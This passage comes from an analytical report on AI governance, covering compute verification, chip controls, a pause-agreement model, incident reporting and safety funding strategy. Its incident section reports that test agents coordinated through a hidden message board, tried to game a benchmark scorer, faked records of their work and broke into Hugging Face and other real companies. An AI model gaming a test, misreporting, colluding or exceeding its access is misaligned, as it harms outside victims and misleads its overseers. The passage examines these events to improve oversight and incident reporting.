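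This catches false records but not missing ones, so inspectors also have to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done, which they can estimate from power meters. If the estimate is twice the declared total, the developer would need to explain the difference.

Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this approach. Developers might design code or data to fool a partial re-run, and repeating a computation doesn't always give exactly the same result. The two sides would also have to build small computing clusters that both could guard, since the records contain valuable secrets.

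Inspectors could also try to recognise AI training from outside, using programs that look at signals such as power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that such programs have identified training with 95% accuracy when users cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested them against a developer that disguises its work.

### Visiting data centres and finding hidden ones

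Inspectors who visit a data centre can compare serial numbers with the records and test whether the machines work. Avellar and Grunewald rate visits as highly effective but expensive and intrusive. In the Supermicro smuggling case, prosecutors say the defendants fooled inspectors with dummy servers that carried copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

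Inspection by video is cheaper but easier to fake, especially with AI-generated footage. Another option is to ask an owner to send back particular chips at short notice. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work well, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export rules.

All of this assumes that inspectors know where to go. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that finding hidden data centres is the part most likely to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the kind of cooling found in hospitals and hotels, and 100 H100s fit into a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one.

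Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a set size, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Satellites are a useful check on the highest of these limits, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach it. They are almost useless for the lowest, which a single container with 100 H100s could pass in about ten months.

A treaty might not be able to keep a high limit for long. If algorithms keep improving at their past rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in under seven years.

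A state that tried hard might also be able to hide a much larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and they estimate that something like a million AI chips have no traceable owner. But if inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Such tracking is probably feasible because so few companies make the chips and their components.

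People may also reveal cheating that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying the methods closest to ready, because they need no new technology. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are.

### Chips that enforce a limit

A chip could also enforce a limit itself. In one design that Ansari describes, the chip has an allowance that shrinks with every computation, and it needs a signed licence to continue once the allowance runs out. The design would spread the security circuits across the chip in 10,000 blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Together they would make up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

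The extra silicon is cheap, but there is no working prototype, and the design would take years to spread. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the feature. A programme that began now would reach that point between about 2032 and 2034, and older chips would keep running without it.

An attacker could also tamper with the blocks, which are spread across the chip and exposed. A rival design, FlexHEG, puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case between the AI chip and everything else. This design is easier to protect, but a single break-in would defeat it, and nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down. Ansari argues that such hardware need not be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does when someone breaks a seal at a nuclear plant.

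Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least mature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It concludes that many agreements could probably be verified, even soon, if governments wanted it badly enough, but that most methods are likely to need years of research first.

Until then, a treaty could fall back on switching chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this wherever inspectors can't be confident that nobody is misusing the chips. Inspectors can easily confirm that a machine is off. But a machine that is off can't do any useful work either, so states would probably accept this only if they were already very worried.

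### An experiment that helped both sides

Rivals have developed verification together before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but neither ratified the treaty for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet tests accurately. In 1988 the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The Americans preferred a cable buried near the explosion, while the Soviets preferred seismometers. The rules that followed allowed both, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

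Both sides gained, because each could now rely on the limit without relying on the other's preferred instrument. The experiment also left the balance between them roughly unchanged.

The United States and China could try something similar with one data centre each. Each side would install its meters in the other's building, and the host would try to fool them. The aim would be to find weak points before a treaty depends on them, which is also why Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts at cheating. The comparison with nuclear testing is limited, because a large nuclear test shakes the ground even if no one declares it, while a hidden training run may leave no trace that a foreign country can detect.

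### How long a pause can hold

Even good instruments help only if a state has time to act on what they detect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which a leader and a follower stop making their AI more capable for three years while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind, and the paper estimates how long it would need to catch up if it secretly resumed work.

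Gan estimates that the follower is 12 months from catching up at the start of the pause, twice the original lead. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader's work. As the follower closes the gap, it has less left to learn from the leader, so it has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own, much slower research.

The leader's time to respond to a violation shrinks during the pause, even while both sides comply and the gap in capability looks the same. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a follower that breaks the agreement later has more chips to do it with.

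Gan assigns each outcome a value to find when the agreement fails. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each side before the cost of monitoring, racing is worth 1.0, and cheating is worth 3.2 if the other side doesn't respond. If the other side notices in time, it resumes work too, and the cheater gets only 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of detection in time reaches about 32%. The shorter the catch-up time, the more monitoring it takes to reach that chance.

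| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | No |

The two sides stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for the follower to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could never start. A commitment by the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend the limit to 25.5 months, because the agreement would be worth more to both sides.

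These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the values and the cost of monitoring and says that some of them are not based on evidence. The 32% chance of detection is also a low requirement, since a cheater would still succeed about two times in three. If governments required a 90% chance, monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much for the agreement to work even on the first day.

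The model also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen systems is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes them, but the leader still reaches the most advanced systems first after it resumes work.

The dates are less convincing than the general point that a treaty gets harder to enforce every month if it stops research but lets chips accumulate. In this model, a treaty that also stopped the growth in chips would keep the catch-up time at 12 months.

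### Who gains from the limits

Of the possible limits, a freeze on chips most clearly preserves the existing order, because it would lock in America's sevenfold advantage over China in computing power. An equal cap on the size of each training run would do nearly the opposite, because the leader could no longer use its extra chips to train a larger model, though it could still run more experiments and serve more users. Inspectors could use much the same instruments to verify both rules, so the neutrality of the instruments is little evidence that the agreement is neutral.

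Gan's model gives a reason to keep the rivals unequal. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and the agreement could not start at the original cost of monitoring. But if both sides expect the leader to end a race with 55% of the control instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement, which then fails after 10.8 months. A bigger lead probably has both effects, so it isn't clear that entrenching the leader would make a treaty last longer.

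The power to enforce limits on AI may be more dangerous than the limits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing AI through chips, which are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms. The same properties would help a government that wanted to shut down its critics or favour certain companies, and the researchers list concentration of power among the main risks. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, imposing controls in advance only where the risks justify it, and reviewing the rules regularly.

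Some critics think strict worldwide control of chips could do more harm than the AI it is meant to restrain, because whoever ran it might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent. They also reject the usual comparison with uranium. A government can track uranium without watching the people who use the electricity it generates, but AI chips have many legitimate uses, and nobody knows how to single out the dangerous uses without intruding on the rest.

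Exempting small users is a good answer to this for now, but it becomes weaker as algorithms improve and the size limit for exemption has to fall. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors covering the smaller sites would be watching universities and ordinary businesses.

### One state's switch or a shared one

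*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) accepts that governments or companies could abuse controls built into chips, and proposes that no single one of them hold the keys. A group of states could set the rules, and any order to restrict chips would need several signatures. Sastry and colleagues propose the same requirement for risky training runs, and compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that open only when more than one person agrees. Gomes also proposes public logs that nobody can secretly alter, rules that expire unless the parties renew them, and seats for civil society groups. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants regional bodies to do some of the checking so that poorer countries help govern the system they use.

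The American checks on exported chips are very different from this, although they could use much of the same technology.

| | One state in control: American export checks | Shared control: a treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit? | The American government | The parties together |
| Whose chips do inspectors check? | Exported chips | Every party's chips |
| Can the laggard see whether the leader has slowed down? | No | Yes |
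| Who could switch chips off? | Washington, if it required such a switch | Several parties together |

A location check run from Washington can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but it gives Beijing no assurance about what OpenAI is training. The check helps enforce the export controls and entrenches the leader as much as they do. Avellar and Grunewald hope the methods could later support an international agreement. That seems technically plausible, but a country that has only seen the methods used against it may be slow to trust them.

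Sharing the keys creates its own problems. If the United States and China each hold one, and chips run until both agree to stop them, a country that cheats can block its own punishment. If chips instead stop unless both agree to renew their licences, either country can shut down the other's AI industry. Giving keys to several more countries would solve this, but both rivals would have to trust those countries. Gomes would make such a shutdown less abrupt by slowing chips that miss a check-in instead of stopping them immediately. Shared control can also let two leading states cooperate with each other while excluding everyone else.

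Shared keys also don't remove the advantage of whoever makes the chips. Beijing would have to trust chips that an American company designed, and it reportedly already suspects that H200s have hidden weaknesses. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the most serious problems with security features inside chips. They suggest attaching separate devices that both sides have examined to the outside of the chips.

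The most neutral arrangement is probably the least powerful: jointly examined meters and seals in every party's large data centres, with no remote switch. It could only report cheating, leaving each state to decide how to respond. Gan notes that American officials who assessed the START nuclear treaty in 1989 also distinguished collecting information from judging whether a violation matters and from having a response ready in time.

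## Incident reporting: its record in AI and in older industries

Inspectors look for cheating, but much of what goes wrong in AI development is accidental, and the developer may be the only one who knows about it. When someone reports a failure, others who run similar systems can look for the same fault before it harms anyone. Aviation and nuclear power each built reporting systems after the kind of disaster that someone else had narrowly avoided earlier.

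### Near misses in the air and at reactors

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding a clearance from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and just missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

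The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send reports to the space agency NASA, which can't punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and puts a large share of the anonymised reports in a public database, where an airline in any country can read them.

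NASA has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust the protection. It is much harder to say how many crashes the reports have prevented. NASA warns that they can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Flying also became safer over the same decades for other reasons, including better engines, training and collision warnings.

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they recovered in time. The operators of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania never got a clear warning about the incident. They made the same mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted.

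The power companies then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every operator of an American commercial reactor belongs to it. Plants report significant events to INPO, which sends the lessons to the other members. INPO also sends teams, including staff borrowed from other plants, to visit and grade each plant about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums.

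In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited INPO with much of the improvement in American nuclear safety after 1979. He also thought that pressure from other companies worked partly because a government regulator could step in if it failed. The system has missed serious problems, including another at Davis-Besse. In 2002, after years of visits from INPO and government inspectors, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

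Nuclear operators have a strong reason to help one another, since an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them, and AI companies have the same reason. But the power companies that founded INPO mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could report problems frankly without losing customers to one another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to the same people, so a frank report by one could send its customers to the others.

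### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, with many of its usual safeguards switched off. It ran the models as agents, which can act on a computer for hours or days, and intended each to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, a store of software packages that they all used. They also found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory.

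METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. OpenAI found in its technical report that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

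| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to a message board, but they advise that the test can continue |
| 4 to 7 July | Agents crash Artifactory; OpenAI rebuilds it and restarts the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible |
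| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate its own agents |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find the connection |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

OpenAI reported quickly once it understood what had happened. The harmful delay came earlier, when staff had seen the warning signs but the people leading the response in early July didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them should have triggered an earlier response. A duty to report incidents to outsiders does little good if the managers responsible for reporting never hear about them.

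The companies made the connection by comparing what each had found. OpenAI had recovered Hugging Face credentials from its agents' files, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If OpenAI had reported the trouble in early July to an authority, it might have made the connection when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July. The agents were still attacking OpenAI's own systems three days later.

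Reporting took much longer in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access happened on 18 June and was discovered in August, but the Australian government didn't learn of it until 10 September, 12 weeks after the access and 10 to 40 days after the discovery. OpenAI told Hugging Face about a day after its first alert, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could have hidden only its own part. When a victim hasn't gone public, whoever discovers the access has much more freedom to decide when to report it.

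### What METR could examine

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on its own systems in mid-July. The seven agreed questions covered the agents' behaviour but not whether OpenAI's safeguards or response had been good enough. The investigators couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, except a general description of the terms. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the report,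 OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that it lied, but couldn't rule this out.

METR did not take payment, but it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It admits that this worry affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure. By contrast, when an American airliner crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its own findings even if the airline objects.

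According to The Decoder, METR wants to run the models involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour when it does a thorough investigation. At OpenAI it could only interview staff and read transcripts. Outsiders still learned far more from this investigation than they could have from a company statement.

### What other developers found

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began checking its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the review. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and within a day found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In one, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

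The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. Without OpenAI's report, they might never have known. This is the best evidence so far that one AI developer's report can help people whom another developer has harmed.

All three incidents took place in tests connected with Irregular, an outside testing company, where a misunderstanding had left internet access on. Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May for much the same reason. Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), which also mentions a similar case at Meta. When developers share a supplier, one fault can affect several of them, as a flaw in a common valve design can affect several nuclear plants, but the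 supplier can also warn them all at once.

Google made sure the three companies knew they had been hacked, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also notified authorities. Google told the public only in September, after The Wall Street Journal found out. Its reason for staying silent, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), was that Gemini had done no damage. Irregular's other affected clients already had the warning, so the silence mainly kept it from the public and from developers who used different testers.

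The reports also led to changes. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more closely and check its suppliers more rigorously, and both companies paused some training. These are reasonable responses, but no study has yet measured how many AI accidents reporting has prevented.

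### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires them for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Broadly similar to California's | Serious incidents, which under the code include major cyberattacks |
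| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report by the office | None required |

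The FRONTIER Act would add a national duty if Congress passed it.

It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face break-in would trigger California's reporting duty. Nobody was hurt, so the duty would depend on the clause about deception, which excludes tests designed to elicit it. ExploitGym tests hacking, but METR found that at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of what the agents had done, so lawyers could argue for or against a duty to report. The European code fits the attack better because it names cyberattacks. But the AI Act mainly covers models on the market, and the model behind most of the attack was for internal use only.

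Shorter reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI announced the connection the day after finding it. A duty to report near misses might have helped more. On 26 May, agents in unrelated training work used other people's leaked credentials to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no link between this and the July attack, but a report could have warned Hugging Face that such agents were able to get in. Aviation's system collects reports of this sort of event, whereas the AI laws mostly require reports only after serious harm.

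A near-miss rule need not send officials a large number of reports. If developers had to report every test run in which a model entered an outsider's system without permission, Anthropic would have had to report six of the runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

### Keeping reports neutral

Incident reports could help rivals by revealing how a developer trains its models. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning and withheld some details about the main model's training. To start its review, Anthropic needed to know only that models had escaped from a test. A developer could therefore give an authority the full account in confidence and publish a short notice about the fault and its remedy. If the fault is in someone else's software, the notice should wait until the supplier has fixed it.

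Removing names protects those who report incidents much less in AI than in aviation. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace, but anyone who follows the AI industry could probably guess which of the three or four leading developers wrote an anonymous report. AI companies would therefore need legal limits on how officials and competitors could use what they disclose.

The burden on small firms depends on how much the first report must contain. A two-page notice costs little. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, and a start-up could hardly afford a similar one. Requiring a short first notice, and more detail only after serious incidents, would keep the cost low. The European code already has firms report in stages.

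Officials could leak incident reports or use them to punish a company they dislike. Aviation reduces this danger by having NASA collect reports while the FAA enforces the rules. California has a similar division, with its emergency office receiving reports and its attorney general enforcing the law. Protection for companies that report should have limits, as it does for pilots, or a reckless company could avoid punishment by reporting its own incidents.

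Letting companies decide what to report is probably the most serious threat to neutrality. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development. Google had not disclosed its own and avoided that pressure over the summer. Voluntary reporting therefore puts the more open company at a disadvantage. A rule requiring reports of specific events, such as unauthorised access to someone else's system, would have covered all three companies, however serious they thought the damage was. Victims and testing companies should be able to report too, since one testing company, Irregular, knew about incidents at several developers.

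Under a rule like this, reporting should barely change which company leads. The doubt about states noted in the opening table still applies to confidential reports, though any developer in China could read OpenAI's public announcement.

The United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Neither government appears to have reported using it. It could matter most if a developer's agents broke into a company in the other country, because the victim might attribute the attack to a foreign intelligence service. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other about nuclear accidents for a similar reason. But a government can pass on only what its developers have told it. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company on 11 July instead of Hugging Face, Washington couldn't have explained the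 attack to Beijing for at least nine days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about it.

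## How to divide effort when the leader is unknown

Someone with a budget for AI safety can spend it on measures such as incident reporting, which help under almost any leader, or on measures such as chip export controls, which help one side lead. To compare them without knowing who will lead, we need a rough idea of how likely each company or state is to end up ahead, and how well things would go if it did.

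### Splitting a measure's effect in two

Let q(L) be the chance that a possible leader L ends up ahead, and W(L) the chance of a good outcome if it does. The overall chance of a good outcome is then Σ q(L)W(L), summed over all possible leaders.

A measure can change both numbers. If the new values are q′(L) and W′(L), the total effect is Σ q′(L)W′(L) − Σ q(L)W(L). Subtracting Σ q′(L)W(L) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but splits it into two sums:

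total effect = Σ q′(L)[W′(L) − W(L)] + Σ [q′(L) − q(L)]W(L)

The sum on the left is the *safety effect*, which measures how much better things would go under each possible leader, weighted by its new chance of leading. The sum on the right is the *selection effect*, which comes from changing who leads. A neutral measure doesn't change q, so it has only a safety effect. An entrenching measure has a selection effect, and may also have a safety effect if a longer lead gives the leader more time for precautions.

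As an illustration, suppose company X has a 40% chance of ending up ahead, and an entrenching measure raises this to 50%. If any other company leads, the chance of a good outcome is 50%. X may be careful or careless, and outsiders can't tell which.

| | If X is careful | If X is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome under X, before the measure | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a good outcome under X, after the measure | 84% | 20% |
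| Safety effect | 50% × 4 = +2 points | 0 |
| Selection effect | 10% × (80 − 50) = +3 points | 10% × (20 − 50) = −3 points |
| Total effect | +5 points | −3 points |

X spends its extra time on safety only if it is careful. For comparison, suppose a published alignment method raises the chance of a good outcome by 3.5 percentage points if a careful X leads and by 1 point otherwise. The expected gain is then 2 points if X is careful (40% × 3.5 + 60% × 1) and 1 point if X is careless.

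The companies' chances of leading add up to 100%, so any increase in X's chance comes from its rivals. The selection effect therefore depends only on how X compares with the companies it displaces. Someone who thinks X is equally likely to be careful or careless expects a 50% chance of a good outcome under X, the same as under its rivals. For that person, the selection effect averages zero, and the entrenching measure is worth only 1 point, which comes entirely from the time a careful X would use well.

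Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, W(L) could differ a lot between leaders and the selection effect could be large, though a large effect is useful only to someone who knows its direction.

### When the entrenching measure wins

Let p be the chance that X is careful. The entrenching measure is worth 5p − 3(1 − p) on average, and the neutral one is worth 2p + (1 − p). The entrenching measure is worth more when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. So a donor who thinks X is only slightly more likely to be careful than careless should still choose the neutral measure.

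People who don't trust themselves to estimate p could prepare for the worst case, which here is a careless X. Every dollar spent on the entrenching measure makes that case worse, so they would spend the whole budget on neutral work. They would do the same even if p were 99%, which seems far too cautious.

Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. Regret is how far a choice falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and the rule minimizes the largest possible regret. Suppose a share x of the budget goes to the entrenching measure, and each measure's effect is proportional to its share. If X turns out to be careful, the donor should have put everything into the entrenching measure, and the regret is 3(1 − x). If X is careless, the donor should have put nothing into it, and the regret is 4x. The two are equal at x = 3/7, so under this rule the donor puts about 43% of the budget into the entrenching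 measure, and the regret is about 1.7 points either way.

A donor could also wait to learn who leads and how careful that leader is, then fund the entrenching measure if the leader is careful, or neutral work if the leader is careless. Money spent later achieves less, so waiting might be worth 3 points if X is careful and 0.5 if X is careless.

| Chance that X is careful | Entrenching | Neutral | Waiting | Best choice |
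|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Neutral |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Waiting |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.0 | Waiting |
| 80% | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 | Entrenching |

Waiting is best when p is between 1/3 and 7/11 (about 64%). That range covers most people who are honestly unsure.

Adding the option to wait also changes the minimax regret answer. The rule now puts 3/11 of the budget into the entrenching measure, holds back the other 8/11, and spends nothing on neutral work today. The rule is a poor guide to exact shares because its answer shifts this much with one added option, but it still offers a reasonable argument against betting the whole budget on one guess about X.

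### Why a mix usually does better

If p is known and effects are proportional to spending, the best plan is to spend everything on the option with the highest average effect. In real projects, effects are rarely proportional to spending. For example, the first few alignment teams can take the most promising problems, which leaves less promising ones for the fiftieth team.

Suppose each measure's effect grows with the square root of its share of the budget, so a quarter of the budget achieves half the full effect. The best split between entrenching and neutral measures is then much less extreme, if we ignore the option of waiting.

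| Chance that X is careful | Best entrenching share, proportional returns | Best entrenching share, diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 31% |
| 60% | 100% | 56% |
| 80% | 100% | 78% |

At 60%, the mix is worth 2.4 points, compared with 1.8 for spending everything on the entrenching measure. At 30%, the entrenching measure does harm on average, so spending any money on it is a mistake. Diminishing returns favour a mix only when each measure in it does some good on average.

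These shares apply to the field as a whole. A donor who provides a small part of the total should look at what others already fund and give to whatever is furthest below its share. Since governments spend far more on enforcing chip controls than a foundation could, a foundation that wants a mix overall can reasonably fund only neutral work.

### What would move the threshold

The 57% threshold depends on the invented values, but the direction it moves holds more generally. The table compares the entrenching measure with the neutral one and again leaves out the option of waiting.

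| Change in the example | Entrenching wins above |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Half of the neutral work's benefit comes too late | 47% |
| Nobody adopts the neutral work | 38% |
| Nobody can undo the entrenchment, so the harm under a careless X doubles | 70% |
| A government can undo most of it, so that harm falls by two-thirds | 40% |

When the window before the decisive period is short, waiting loses the most value. If delay reduced the value of waiting by another fifth, waiting would never be the best option, whatever p was. Slow neutral work also loses value, such as verification hardware that may not be widespread until the 2030s. But many entrenching measures need new laws, which are also slow to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A short window therefore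 favours measures people can take immediately, such as publishing a safety method and enforcing existing chip rules.

Mistakes about who is careful are more dangerous when everyone makes the same one. Suppose nine funders start from even odds that X is careful, and each judges correctly 60% of the time. If they judge independently, their majority is right 73% of the time, which is enough to justify entrenching X if the majority thinks it careful. If they all rely on the same company blog posts and the same friends inside the company, they all reach the same judgment, which is right only 60% of the time, so they should wait.

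A company's lead may itself be evidence that it is careless. In most race models, precautions slow developers down, so careless ones take the lead more often. If a careless company is twice as likely as a careful one to lead, someone who gave a company a 60% chance of being careful should lower that to 43% after learning that it leads.

An entrenching measure is also riskier if nobody can reverse it. Ending a tax break is easy, but breaking up a merged national project may be impossible. A donor needs to be much surer about the leader before supporting a measure that is hard to reverse.

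Neutral work loses its advantage if developers ignore it. This is a concern because the weakest companies' safety grades hardly improved between 2025 and 2026. Even then, the threshold falls only to 38%. Below that, the entrenching measure does harm on average, so it isn't worth switching to even if neutral work fails. The money might be better spent getting developers to adopt the neutral methods, for instance by making adoption a condition of government contracts.

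### Backlash against seeking power

The example treats other people as passive, though they may resist a measure that strengthens someone else. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024), who then worked at OpenAI, argues that the AI safety community provokes this resistance more than most advocacy groups do. He calls the community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their motives. They raise a lot of money, seek influence in governments and companies, recruit students and try to prevent the release of research and model weights.

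Ngo thinks that outsiders judge such actions mostly by who gains power. This is sensible, since people who want power can usually give a good argument for what they do. He lists several kinds of backlash, including journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy and a movement to speed up open-source AI. He also expects the struggles to get harder as more people realise that control over AI is worth having, because those who are best at winning power will join in and safety advocates may lose to them.

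China's reaction in September 2026 to Amodei's call for a slowdown fits this account. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Although the plan would slow American companies, Beijing still saw it as a way to keep them ahead. Beijing might have objected to any American proposal, but this one made the objection easy because it began with developers in the United States and other democracies.

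If backlash cuts the entrenching measure's benefit under a careful X from 5 points to 3, the threshold rises from 57% to 80%, a bigger change than any in the table above.

Neutral work still has some of the same problem. Ngo's list includes fundraising, hiring people who worry about AI risk, and trying to shape the values of AI systems, which is what much alignment research does. A foundation that pays only for published research can still gain a lot of influence over who works in the field.

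Ngo advises favouring work that the public will see as legitimate, such as informing people about AI or building safeguards against concentrated power. He would put less weight on whether decision-makers already worry about AI and more on whether they are competent, because he expects sensible people to become worried as the risks get clearer. He also warns against feeling responsible for *ensuring* a good outcome. People who feel this way try to control everyone who might spoil their plan, and when that backfires, they become more worried and try to control even more.

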